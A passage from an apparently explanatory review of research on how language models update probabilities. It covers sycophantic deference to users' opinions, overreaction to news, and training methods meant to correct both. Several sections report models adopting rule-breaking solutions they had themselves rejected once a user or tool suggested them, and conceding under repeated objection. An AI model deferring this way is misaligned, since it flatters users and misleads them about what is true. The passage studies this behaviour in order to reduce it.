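| BayesSFT, single answer | 3.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
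| BayesDPO, single answer | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Untrained, five samples | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| BayesSFT, five samples | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| BayesDPO, five samples | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In single answers, BayesSFT nearly removed the extra influence of a user's opinion compared with a stranger's, but largely because the model started to follow strangers too. With five samples, the model's total response to a user's opinion rose. BayesDPO lowered the total response on both measures, which makes it the more promising method. The researchers trained only one model, with a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether either method would help a larger one.

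BayesSFT's training target is also questionable. The model learns to give the same answer whether or not the user offers an opinion, which is correct only if the opinion carries no information.

The same team also tried correcting the models' probabilities afterwards. They adjusted the priors to match known outcomes and multiplied the odds of each posterior by the same factor. This reduced the gap between the stated and implied posteriors, while adjusting the priors alone increased it. But multiplying the prior and posterior odds by the same factor leaves the implied likelihood ratio unchanged, so the method can't reduce how strongly a model reacts. As a result, the measured sycophancy hardly changed.

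### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used a reward that can also be computed without knowing the correct answers. They assume that the model repeats the user's view with probability λ and otherwise reports its own belief, and training aims to lower λ. Suppose a model would answer "true" 30% of the time on its own, and λ is 0.4. If the user says "true", the model will answer "true" 0.6 × 30% + 40%, or 58%, of the time.

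The reward comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec designed for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. The model answers each question 64 times. Each response also predicts what percentage of people would say "true", which stands in for a prediction about the other responses. The score is then:

reward = log(actual share giving this answer / predicted share) − penalty for a poor prediction

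The predicted share is the geometric mean of all 64 predictions. Suppose the user says "true", 60% of the responses agree, and every response predicted that 75% would. "True" is less common than predicted and scores log(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. "False" is more common than predicted and scores log(0.40/0.25), or +0.47. Every response gets the same penalty of 0.05, so "false" still scores higher, and training makes it more likely next time.

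If every response had predicted 50% instead, "true" would have been more common than predicted, and the reward would have encouraged sycophancy. The method therefore works only if the model learns to predict its own answers reasonably well. Honest answers should then have an advantage, because responses that reach an answer independently predict a higher share for it than other responses do, so the group's average prediction tends to be too low.

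Mytsyk and colleagues proved that honest responses receive a higher average reward than sycophantic ones when the group is very large, but not that training lowers λ. If all 64 responses confidently agree with the user and predict that agreement, they all receive zero reward, so the reward can't correct a model that always defers to the user.

The training worked well for one model and poorly for most of the others. On 100 test questions, SmolLM3-3B changed its answer 23% of the time when the user gave an opinion before training, and 4% of the time after. Its accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. But three other models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, changed their answers 1 to 3 percentage points more often after training. A fifth, Phi-3, improved by 9 points, but only at a checkpoint the researchers picked by hand, because with further training it gave the same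 answer to every question.

Training SmolLM3-3B on examples with known answers reduced its changes to 1%, using about an eightieth of the computing power that the Bayesian Truth Serum required. The Bayesian Truth Serum is therefore mainly useful when correct answers are unavailable. It is also unclear why it works, because rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions reduced sycophancy by 14 points, even though that reward doesn't depend on which answer a response gives.

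These tests count changed answers, so they can't show whether a model's probability moved by the right amount. A model whose confidence in its answer drops from 95% to 55% keeps that answer, while one whose confidence drops from 52% to 48% changes it. Never changing an answer is ideal only if users never know anything useful. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward will preserve the error if a model's beliefs are wrong.

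### When the user keeps disagreeing

The same team also tested conversations in which the user objects repeatedly. They adapted SYCON-Bench, a set of five-turn conversations, so that the model had to choose between two answers on every turn, and counted how many turns it held its position. After training, all five models held their positions longer, by an average of 0.2 to 1.0 turns, and the increase was statistically significant for three of them.

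A model that holds out longer doesn't necessarily have better judgment. In two of the three kinds of conversation, a model could get a perfect score by never changing its answer. In the third, the correct option varied, so a model that always picked the same one would average about 2.5 turns. Phi-3, which improved the most overall, reached 2.96 turns.

None of these results show how a model's probability changes as a user keeps objecting. A model could give in on the fourth turn because its confidence in its answer had fallen with each repetition, or because the user had just offered a good argument. Kawada and Kellis found that models largely ignore word-for-word repetition, but frustrated users tend to rephrase. If the user is right 70% of the time and offers no new reason, a model that starts by giving the user's claim a 30% chance should move to 50% after the first objection and stay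 there. Researchers could test this by asking for a probability after every turn.

Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that a model's concession to a user could also be hard to reverse. Once the model concedes, the user's view becomes its own visible answer, and its confidence in that answer might rise as it does for any other answer it has given. This is untested because the study used only one round of advice.

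### Users who know more than the model

The strongest objection to calling this behaviour an error is that users often know things the model doesn't, such as their own symptoms, what happened at their meeting, or what news broke after the model's training ended. A model trained to resist users' claims could therefore become worse at forecasting.

Kawada and Kellis's calculations support part of this objection. They considered a source that is right 80% of the time and otherwise suggests something close to the truth, on arithmetic problems that a model sometimes gets right. Compared with consulting this source only when it helped, always consulting it lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, and never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points. On hard problems, then, deferring too much can reduce a model's accuracy less than deferring too little.

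Whether a suggestion helps depends on how well the model already does on the problem. Even a wrong suggestion, if close to the truth, raised the model's success rate from 0.4% to 16% on problems it almost never solved, but lowered the rate to 41% on problems it always solved by itself.

The objection doesn't justify deference when the model can tell that the suggestion is wrong. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles along with proposed solutions that broke the rules. When asked to check these solutions in a separate prompt, eleven models rejected at least 90% of them. When the same solutions appeared as suggestions during puzzle solving, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had rejected. They did this whether the suggestion came from a tool or the user, although on arithmetic they kept more of their prior after a user's sentence than after a tool's report.

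On arithmetic problems, models accepted wrong answers more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is". The typical difference was 18 percentage points. A calculator deserves more trust than a guess, but the model can't check that the user used one.

An experiment can separate justified deference from sycophancy by setting the user's reliability. The researchers would state in the prompt how often the user had been right on similar questions, and make the user's claims correct at that rate. If a rational model started at 30%, its answers would follow the first table in this section, from 30% for a user who is right half the time to 79% for one who is right 90% of the time. A model that ignored the user's claims would stay at 30%, and a purely sycophantic one would rise by the same amount regardless of the user's record. Attributing the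 claims to a stranger with the same record and reasons would show whether the word "I" has an effect of its own.

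## Training and procedures for more stable updating

Developers who want a model to overreact less can reword the prompt, change the procedure around the model, or train the model. Rewording has helped a little, and training has helped a good deal more, at least on tasks like the training tasks. It is less clear whether the improvement carries over to other tasks, and some methods make a model's answers steadier without making them more accurate.

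### Warnings in the prompt

Chen and colleagues tested several warnings on GPT-4o. They gave the model 12 months of US stock market returns and asked whether the market would rise, fall or stay level over the next six months. The coefficients in the table show how strongly the model's answer depended on the latest month's return. A good forecaster's coefficient would be close to zero, because none of the past monthly returns significantly predicted the next six months.

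| Instruction added to the prompt | Coefficient on the latest month |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9.17 |
| Analyse the data and consider an appropriate model | 7.61 |
| Summary of research on how investors extrapolate | 6.21 |

The best prompt removed just under a third of the effect. It explained that investors often expect recent trends to continue, that these expectations predict returns poorly, and that the model should consider whether the trend might reverse. A general instruction to avoid human biases did little.

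So whoever writes the warning has to name the specific error, which requires already knowing which way the model errs. The same warning could do harm if the trend was likely to continue. Prompts can also fix one problem and cause another. When Igoe and colleagues told models to start from a prior of 50% on the biological hypotheses in EDB-Bio, the models' probabilities became somewhat better calibrated, but the models got worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

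### Adjusting and combining forecasts

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and shrink its updates afterwards. Igoe and colleagues note that multiplying a model's updates in decibans by its update slope β would make them the right size on average. The forecaster who went from 20% to 70% after the central banker's gloomy speech made an update of 9.7 decibans. If this forecaster's β is 0.5, the corrected update is 4.8 decibans and the answer becomes 43%, as Bayes' rule requires.

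Estimating β requires many questions with known outcomes, and the estimate may not hold for other kinds of questions. The correction shrinks good updates along with excessive ones. Igoe and colleagues tried a related method, fitting a curve that converts stated probabilities into the frequencies at which hypotheses turned out to be true. The adjusted probabilities were nearly as well calibrated as those of the models they trained. But the curve doesn't change the ranking of the hypotheses, so it can't help a model tell true ones from false ones.

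When the evidence is a set of news articles, the model can make a separate forecast from each one. Lu and Zhang tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, the small model whose forecasts rose with the number of articles it read. They added one forecast made without any article and took the median of all the forecasts. The Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222, because extra articles no longer pushed the forecast up. That score is still worse than the 0.159 the model got without any news.

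The median also ignores how independent pieces of evidence combine. Suppose three independent articles each have a likelihood ratio of 3, and the claim starts at 20%. A forecast from any one article should be 43%, so the median is 43%, but the three articles together justify 87%. The method therefore suits ten reports of one poll better than reports of ten different polls. It also fails when most of the articles contain the same error, because the median will reflect that error.

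### A written belief that the model carries forward

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecaster that sees its own earlier forecast, which most experiments on updating hide from the model. At each of up to ten steps, the model reads the question, its earlier notes and the latest search results. It then writes a new set of notes, called a belief state, which contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. In the same reply, it chooses its next action, such as running another search or submitting its forecast.

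One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. It didn't. In one of five runs, the forecast went as follows:

| Step | Probability | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50% | No information yet |
| 1 | 5% | Attempts to rename places usually fail |
| 2 | 65% | There was an executive order, and Google Maps had changed its label |
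| 3 to 9 | 65% | Further searches were inconclusive |
| 10 | 28% | WorldAtlas used fixed map images, which sites are slow to replace |

The model made the last change without a new search result, by combining clues it had already found. The other four runs missed the point about fixed images. But going from 5% to 65% implies a likelihood ratio of about 35. The total squared movement, including the final drop to zero, was 0.78, about three times what a question starting at 50% should produce on average. One path can't prove overreaction, but this one shows that keeping notes doesn't prevent large swings.

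Murphy tested the system with and without the belief state on 400 past ForecastBench questions. The score is the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which is 50 for a forecaster who always answers 50% and 100 for a perfect one.

| Model | Without belief state | Change with belief state | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
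| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.00 |

Nearly all the improvement came on questions from prediction websites, where the prompt included the current market price or crowd forecast. On these questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without the notes and 84.2 with them. It would have scored 81.5 by repeating the price. Without the notes, the model may have moved too far from a good starting estimate after reading search results, and the notes may have kept it closer. The spread between runs on the same question also fell by about two-thirds for both Gemini models, but not for GPT-5.4.

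Murphy doesn't claim to know why the notes helped. They may also have led to better searches. Another possible cause is how unfinished runs were scored. Runs without notes that failed to submit a forecast counted as 50%, while runs with notes could fall back on the last written probability. Murphy left out an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, because most of its runs without notes failed this way. A smaller number of such failures might have contributed to the Gemini results.

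The notes seem to keep most of the important information. In a smaller test, Murphy deleted the older history at each step, so the model saw only its latest notes and the newest result. The score rose from 72.7 to 75.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Why explicit Bayesian arithmetic did worse

In this system the model simply writes down its new probability, with no formula linking it to the old one. Murphy also tried applying Bayes' rule directly. For each set of search results, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event was going to happen, and in a separate call, how typical they would be if it wasn't. The log of the ratio between the ratings, after adding 0.5 to each, served as the weight of evidence. The program then added up the weights:

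final log-odds = initial log-odds + α × sum of the weights

Here α discounts overlapping evidence. On 80 questions with the same search results, the best version of this method scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, compared with 70.4 for the written belief state and 63.1 for the initial probability alone. Murphy chose the best α for the explicit method using the same 80 questions, which favored that method in the comparison.

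The arithmetic was correct, but its inputs were poor because typicality ratings aren't probabilities. Ratings of 8 and 4 always give a likelihood ratio of 1.9, whatever difference in probability they were meant to express, and even decisive evidence can't exceed a ratio of 21. Asking the model for the ratio directly was worse, producing exaggerated weights that were often in the wrong direction.

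Overlap between search results was probably another problem. When the model rated the raw text without seeing earlier evidence, the best α was 0.05, which means ignoring 95% of the measured weight. Giving the model short summaries and its earlier notes raised the best α to 0.35. But a single discount shrinks new information as much as repeated information, while a model that reads all the evidence together can discount just the repetition.

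### Imitating a Bayesian

Another approach is to train the model on the answers a Bayesian would give. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) introduced this method with a flight recommendation task. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, the method addresses the tendency of models without special training to rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option, instead of working out what a particular user prefers.

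The task has five rounds. In each, the model is shown three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. It is then told which flight the user chose. The user has a hidden weight for each feature, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, and always picks the flight with the highest weighted total. A computer program can solve this exactly by starting with a probability for every possible set of weights, updating them after each choice, and recommending the flight with the highest expected value.

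Bayesian teaching trains the model on this program's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The usual alternative is to train on the flights the user actually chose. Wrong recommendations can teach the model more than right answers because they depend only on the evidence so far, which gives the model a pattern it can learn. The right answer depends partly on information the model doesn't have, since nobody can know in the first round what the user likes.

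In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B to examine what the two kinds of training change inside a model. The version trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, the one trained on users' choices agreed 69% of the time, and the untrained one was close to the 33% expected from guessing. This comparison favours Bayesian teaching, because the version trained that way had learned to copy the program.

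The internal tests are more informative. The researchers used probes, which are simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes could recover beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions, though more accurately in the version trained with Bayesian teaching. To test whether these beliefs affected the models' recommendations, the researchers mixed in the internal activity that usually accompanies a particular preference, such as a dislike of high prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same.

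| Test | Trained on the program's answers | Trained on users' choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct response to an inserted belief | 77% | 52% |
| Correct response when the belief came from the other version | 61% | 61% |
| Agreement with the program, model's own recommendations | 84% | 69% |
| Agreement when an exact formula used the model's decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |

Inserting a belief into the version trained on users' choices barely changed its output. A formula applied to that version's decoded beliefs gave much better recommendations than the model did, so the model contained useful information that it wasn't using. The version trained with Bayesian teaching used almost all the information the probes could find. Its remaining errors seem to come mainly from imperfect beliefs, although the probes may have missed some information.

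Neither trained version did significantly worse when the researchers shuffled the first four rounds, which is encouraging given the order effects in other models. But the study measures recommendations, and a model can recommend the right flight while assigning it far too high a probability. Both trained versions put more probability on their top choice than the Bayesian program would, which isn't surprising because the training examples gave them the program's choices but not its probabilities. The method also needs a problem that a program can solve exactly, so it can't be used for most news.

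### Rewarding honest probabilities

Scoring rules need only the outcome. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 on EDB-Bio with this reward:

reward = 1 − (p − θ)²

Here p is the probability the model states, and θ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. To see why honesty pays, suppose the evidence justifies a probability of q. The model then gets 1 − (1 − p)² with probability q and 1 − p² with probability 1 − q. The average simplifies to:

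expected reward = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The model can't change q, so it can only reduce the last term, which is zero when p equals q. Exaggerating in either direction therefore lowers the expected reward. Some other rewards seem sensible but lack this property. One is 1 minus the absolute difference between p and θ, which the table compares with the reward above for a claim that is 43% likely to be true.

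| Stated probability | Average reward, squared distance | Average reward, plain distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| 43% | 0.755 | 0.510 |
| 70% | 0.682 | 0.472 |
| 100% | 0.430 | 0.430 |

With plain distance, the best answer is 0%, so a model would learn to treat every claim as certainly true or certainly false.

If a model gives the right probability both before and after it reads a result, its update is also the right size. Training a model to give accurate probabilities for hypotheses with different amounts of evidence should therefore reduce overreaction, even though the reward doesn't score updates directly.

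Training reduced overreaction in Igoe and colleagues' models, which they call Ibis0. The version that states a probability without written reasoning had a β of 0.89, up from 0.13 before training, so its updates shrank from eight times the correct size to about 1.1 times. It also combined conflicting results more consistently, with its error falling from 7.54 decibans to less than 1. Written reasoning improved the untrained model's forecasts but not the trained model's.

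The Ibis0 classifier, which had the best Brier score but a β of only 0.41, gives its probability as a single number from a special output layer. Its training used a different, logarithmic scoring rule that also rewards honesty, yet its error in combining conflicting results was 4.16 decibans. Rewarding honesty therefore isn't enough to determine how a model will update. Honest probabilities guarantee correct updates only when every forecast is right, which training doesn't achieve.

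### Do better probabilities lead to better experiments?

Igoe and colleagues also used Ibis0 to choose which experiment to look at next. For each candidate, a second trained model generated one hypothetical result that supported the candidate's own hypothesis and one that didn't. Ibis0 estimated how much each result would reduce its uncertainty about the main hypothesis. The first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits, compared with 0.062 bits for the best choice by a model that simply picked from the list.

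That 2.5-fold advantage is partly a result of how the experiments were chosen and scored. The researchers measured the reduction with the Ibis0 classifier, whose own updates are too large, and the method had picked experiments expected to move an Ibis0 model. They also measured the probability given to the correct conclusion, which is closer to the truth. The method reached a given level on this measure with 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice, but did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5. When Ibis0 simply picked an experiment from the list, it did no better than the other models, so its better probabilities helped only when a procedure used them explicitly.

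The training also carried over only partly from one area of biology to another. The researchers trained the classifier on two areas and tested it on the third. It kept 70% of the fully trained classifier's performance on the drug data but only 26% on the genetic associations. Its probabilities stayed at roughly the right level, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Even the calibration may not hold elsewhere, because half the hypotheses in each area were true. A model that had only learned to keep its answers centred on 50% would appear well calibrated in all three.

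### Market prices instead of outcomes

When a model trains on outcomes, a single lucky result can reward the worse forecast. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much this matters, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy of a small Qwen model trained on the real answers. A second copy trained on random outcomes, with each answer treated as a probability, so an answer of 40 became 100 four times in ten and 0 otherwise. A third copy got a reward only for using the right format.

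After 512 problems, the copy trained on real answers was right about 75% of the time, and the copy trained on random outcomes about 65%. The latter did slightly worse than the copy that had learned only the format, because so few examples were not enough to overcome the noise in the outcomes.

Levy found something similar with real questions. Models trained on the outcomes of past events ended up answering 50% to every question. So Levy treated the current prices of the 512 busiest markets on Polymarket, a betting site, as the true probabilities, and gave the models short news summaries. The table shows the cross-entropy between the models' forecasts and the prices, where lower is better.

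| Model | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | Not trained |

After training, even the smallest model came closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but Claude improved much more than the small models with longer news summaries. The market can be wrong, though, and if traders react too slowly to a kind of news, a model trained on their prices will learn to do so too.

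Levy reports that incorrect summaries still consistently misled all the trained models. In one case, the summary wrongly concluded that a market on whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break had already resolved to "yes", and the trained model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%.

Levy also warns, in a note added in October 2026, that a flaw in the training algorithm weakens the results on outcomes. The algorithm compares several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by the spread of those rewards. Suppose the true probability is 90% and the model's answers are close to it. Raising an answer by one percentage point increases the reward by about 0.002 when the event happens and reduces it by about 0.018 when it doesn't. Since the event happens nine times in ten, the two effects balance, as they should. But dividing by the spread makes every gain and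 loss the same size, so nine pushes upward outweigh one push downward and the model drifts towards 100%.

This flaw favours extreme answers, so it doesn't obviously explain why Levy's models settled on 50%. The small number of examples is a likelier cause. Ibis0 did learn from outcomes, but it had 96,000 training hypotheses. Prices are therefore most useful when there are few resolved questions. Levy used only one price per question, but prices change every day, so a developer could target updates directly by training a model on the change in price after each news story.

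### Training against extrapolation

Researchers who know exactly which error they want to remove can train a model on corrected answers. Gao and colleagues did this for Qwen3-32B, which had overreacted to the latest value in artificial series and to the latest month's stock returns. To limit damage to the model's other abilities, they froze its original weights and trained a small set of added ones, usually less than 1% of the total. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

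For the artificial series, training used about 30,000 examples whose target was the best possible forecast instead of the next value. Like market prices, these targets don't include the luck in the actual outcome. The overreaction nearly disappeared on new series. The coefficient b, which is negative when revisions are too large, went from −0.456 to −0.073 when the latest value was uninformative, and from −0.260 to −0.027 when it was the best forecast. None of the remaining values differed significantly from zero.

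Nobody knows the best forecast for stock returns, so the researchers trained the model on the returns that followed, using data from 2001 to 2011, and tested it on data from 2016 to 2024. Before training, if one stock had returned 10 percentage points more than another in the previous month, the model forecast a return 3.9 points higher for it. After training, the model's forecast for that stock was 1.2 points lower than for the other. Gao and colleagues describe this as a correction, and the direction is now right, since recent winners tend to do slightly worse. The size may still be wrong, because reversals may have been stronger or weaker in the training years than in later years.

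Both tests used the same kind of task as the training. A model that has learned not to extrapolate a series of returns might still overreact to an article about them.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tried to stabilise a model's beliefs without giving it any correct answers. They asked models the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, leaving the earlier answers in the prompt. A model's own answers contain no new evidence, so its probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

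The researchers shortened this unstable period in two ways. In the first, they asked the model the question several times separately and put those "seed" answers in the prompt. In the second, they trained the model so that its probabilities for early answers matched its own probabilities for later ones. Like the BayesSFT and BayesDPO methods for reducing sycophancy, this training uses only the model's own numbers. Both methods reduced the drift, and they worked best together.

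Reducing drift had mixed effects on answer quality. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right.

| Method | Correct answers | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking once, as usual | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 |
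| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| Consistency training, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

Without seeds, the model settled into a stable pattern of answers that was right much less often than its ordinary answer. Five seeds restored its accuracy and reduced the drift but nearly doubled the calibration error compared with asking once. Combining five seeds with training gave the best calibration, and also did better than asking once on the other two sets of questions. But with only one seed, the trained model was worse calibrated than the ordinary one on a set of science questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are true.

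### Does better belief formation carry over?

Much of this work is driven by the hope that a model could learn to handle evidence properly once and then do so everywhere. Sun and colleagues tested part of that hope by training Qwen3-8B in four ways and checking whether better probabilities led to better decisions. They used tables of past cases, weather reports with a risk of severe hail, and clinical notes about patients who might have a respiratory infection. They could calculate the correct probability in all three. The decisions were whether to apply a label, issue a warning or send a patient for further tests, given how serious each kind of mistake would be.

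They asked for the decision either in a separate conversation or straight after the model had stated its probability.

| What the training rewarded | Stated probabilities | Decisions in a separate conversation | Decisions after stating a probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate probabilities | Better | Much smaller gains | Better |
| Good decisions | Slightly better | Better | Much smaller gains |
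| Both, on separate examples | Better | Better | Better |
| An accurate probability, then a decision that fits it | Better | Smaller gains | Among the best |

A model trained only on probabilities could therefore give a good estimate and then make a decision that does not match it. Training only on decisions hardly improved the model's stated probabilities, so it seems to have learned to choose actions directly from the evidence. The pattern was broadly the same in Llama 3.1 8B.

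Models trained with some costs also made better decisions with costs they hadn't seen, and most of the gains survived when Sun and colleagues added a third option, to defer the decision. But they trained a separate version of the model for each of the three tasks, so their results don't show whether training on hail would improve forecasts about patients. They also asked for only one probability per case, after the model had all the evidence, so they didn't measure updates.

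These results suggest that a model trained to update well in one format may still overreact in another. If it forecasts elections in a chat and also bets on them through a separate program, its stated probability might rise by the right amount after a new poll while its bets still shift too much. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, training on both formats, with separate examples of each, worked best.

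### Why a model shouldn't simply move less

Rewarding a model for small changes in its estimates could teach it to ignore evidence. A model that never changes its estimates has no drift, no excess movement and a Martingale Score of zero, but it is useless for forecasts that should change with the news.

It can also be less accurate than a model that overreacts. Suppose a claim starts at 50% and a forecaster sees one signal with a known chance of being right. The table shows the average Brier score for forecasters who treat the signal differently.

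| How often the signal is right | Correct update | Evidence counted twice | Evidence counted eight times | No update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.248 | 0.250 | 0.327 | 0.250 |
| 75% | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When the signal is stronger, counting the evidence twice is clearly better than ignoring it, and even counting it eight times is no worse than ignoring it. When the signal is weak, ignoring it makes forecasts only slightly worse, while counting it eight times makes them substantially worse. Leaving an estimate unchanged is therefore a reasonable response to a stream of minor stories but a bad response to important news.

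Researchers would have to test models on both weak and strong evidence to distinguish a well-trained model from one that has only learned not to change its estimates. For example, a model that gives a 20% chance of a rate cut should barely change its estimate after reading another commentator's opinion, but should raise it to almost 100% when the central bank announces the cut. A test that used only the commentator's opinion would not detect a model that never updates.
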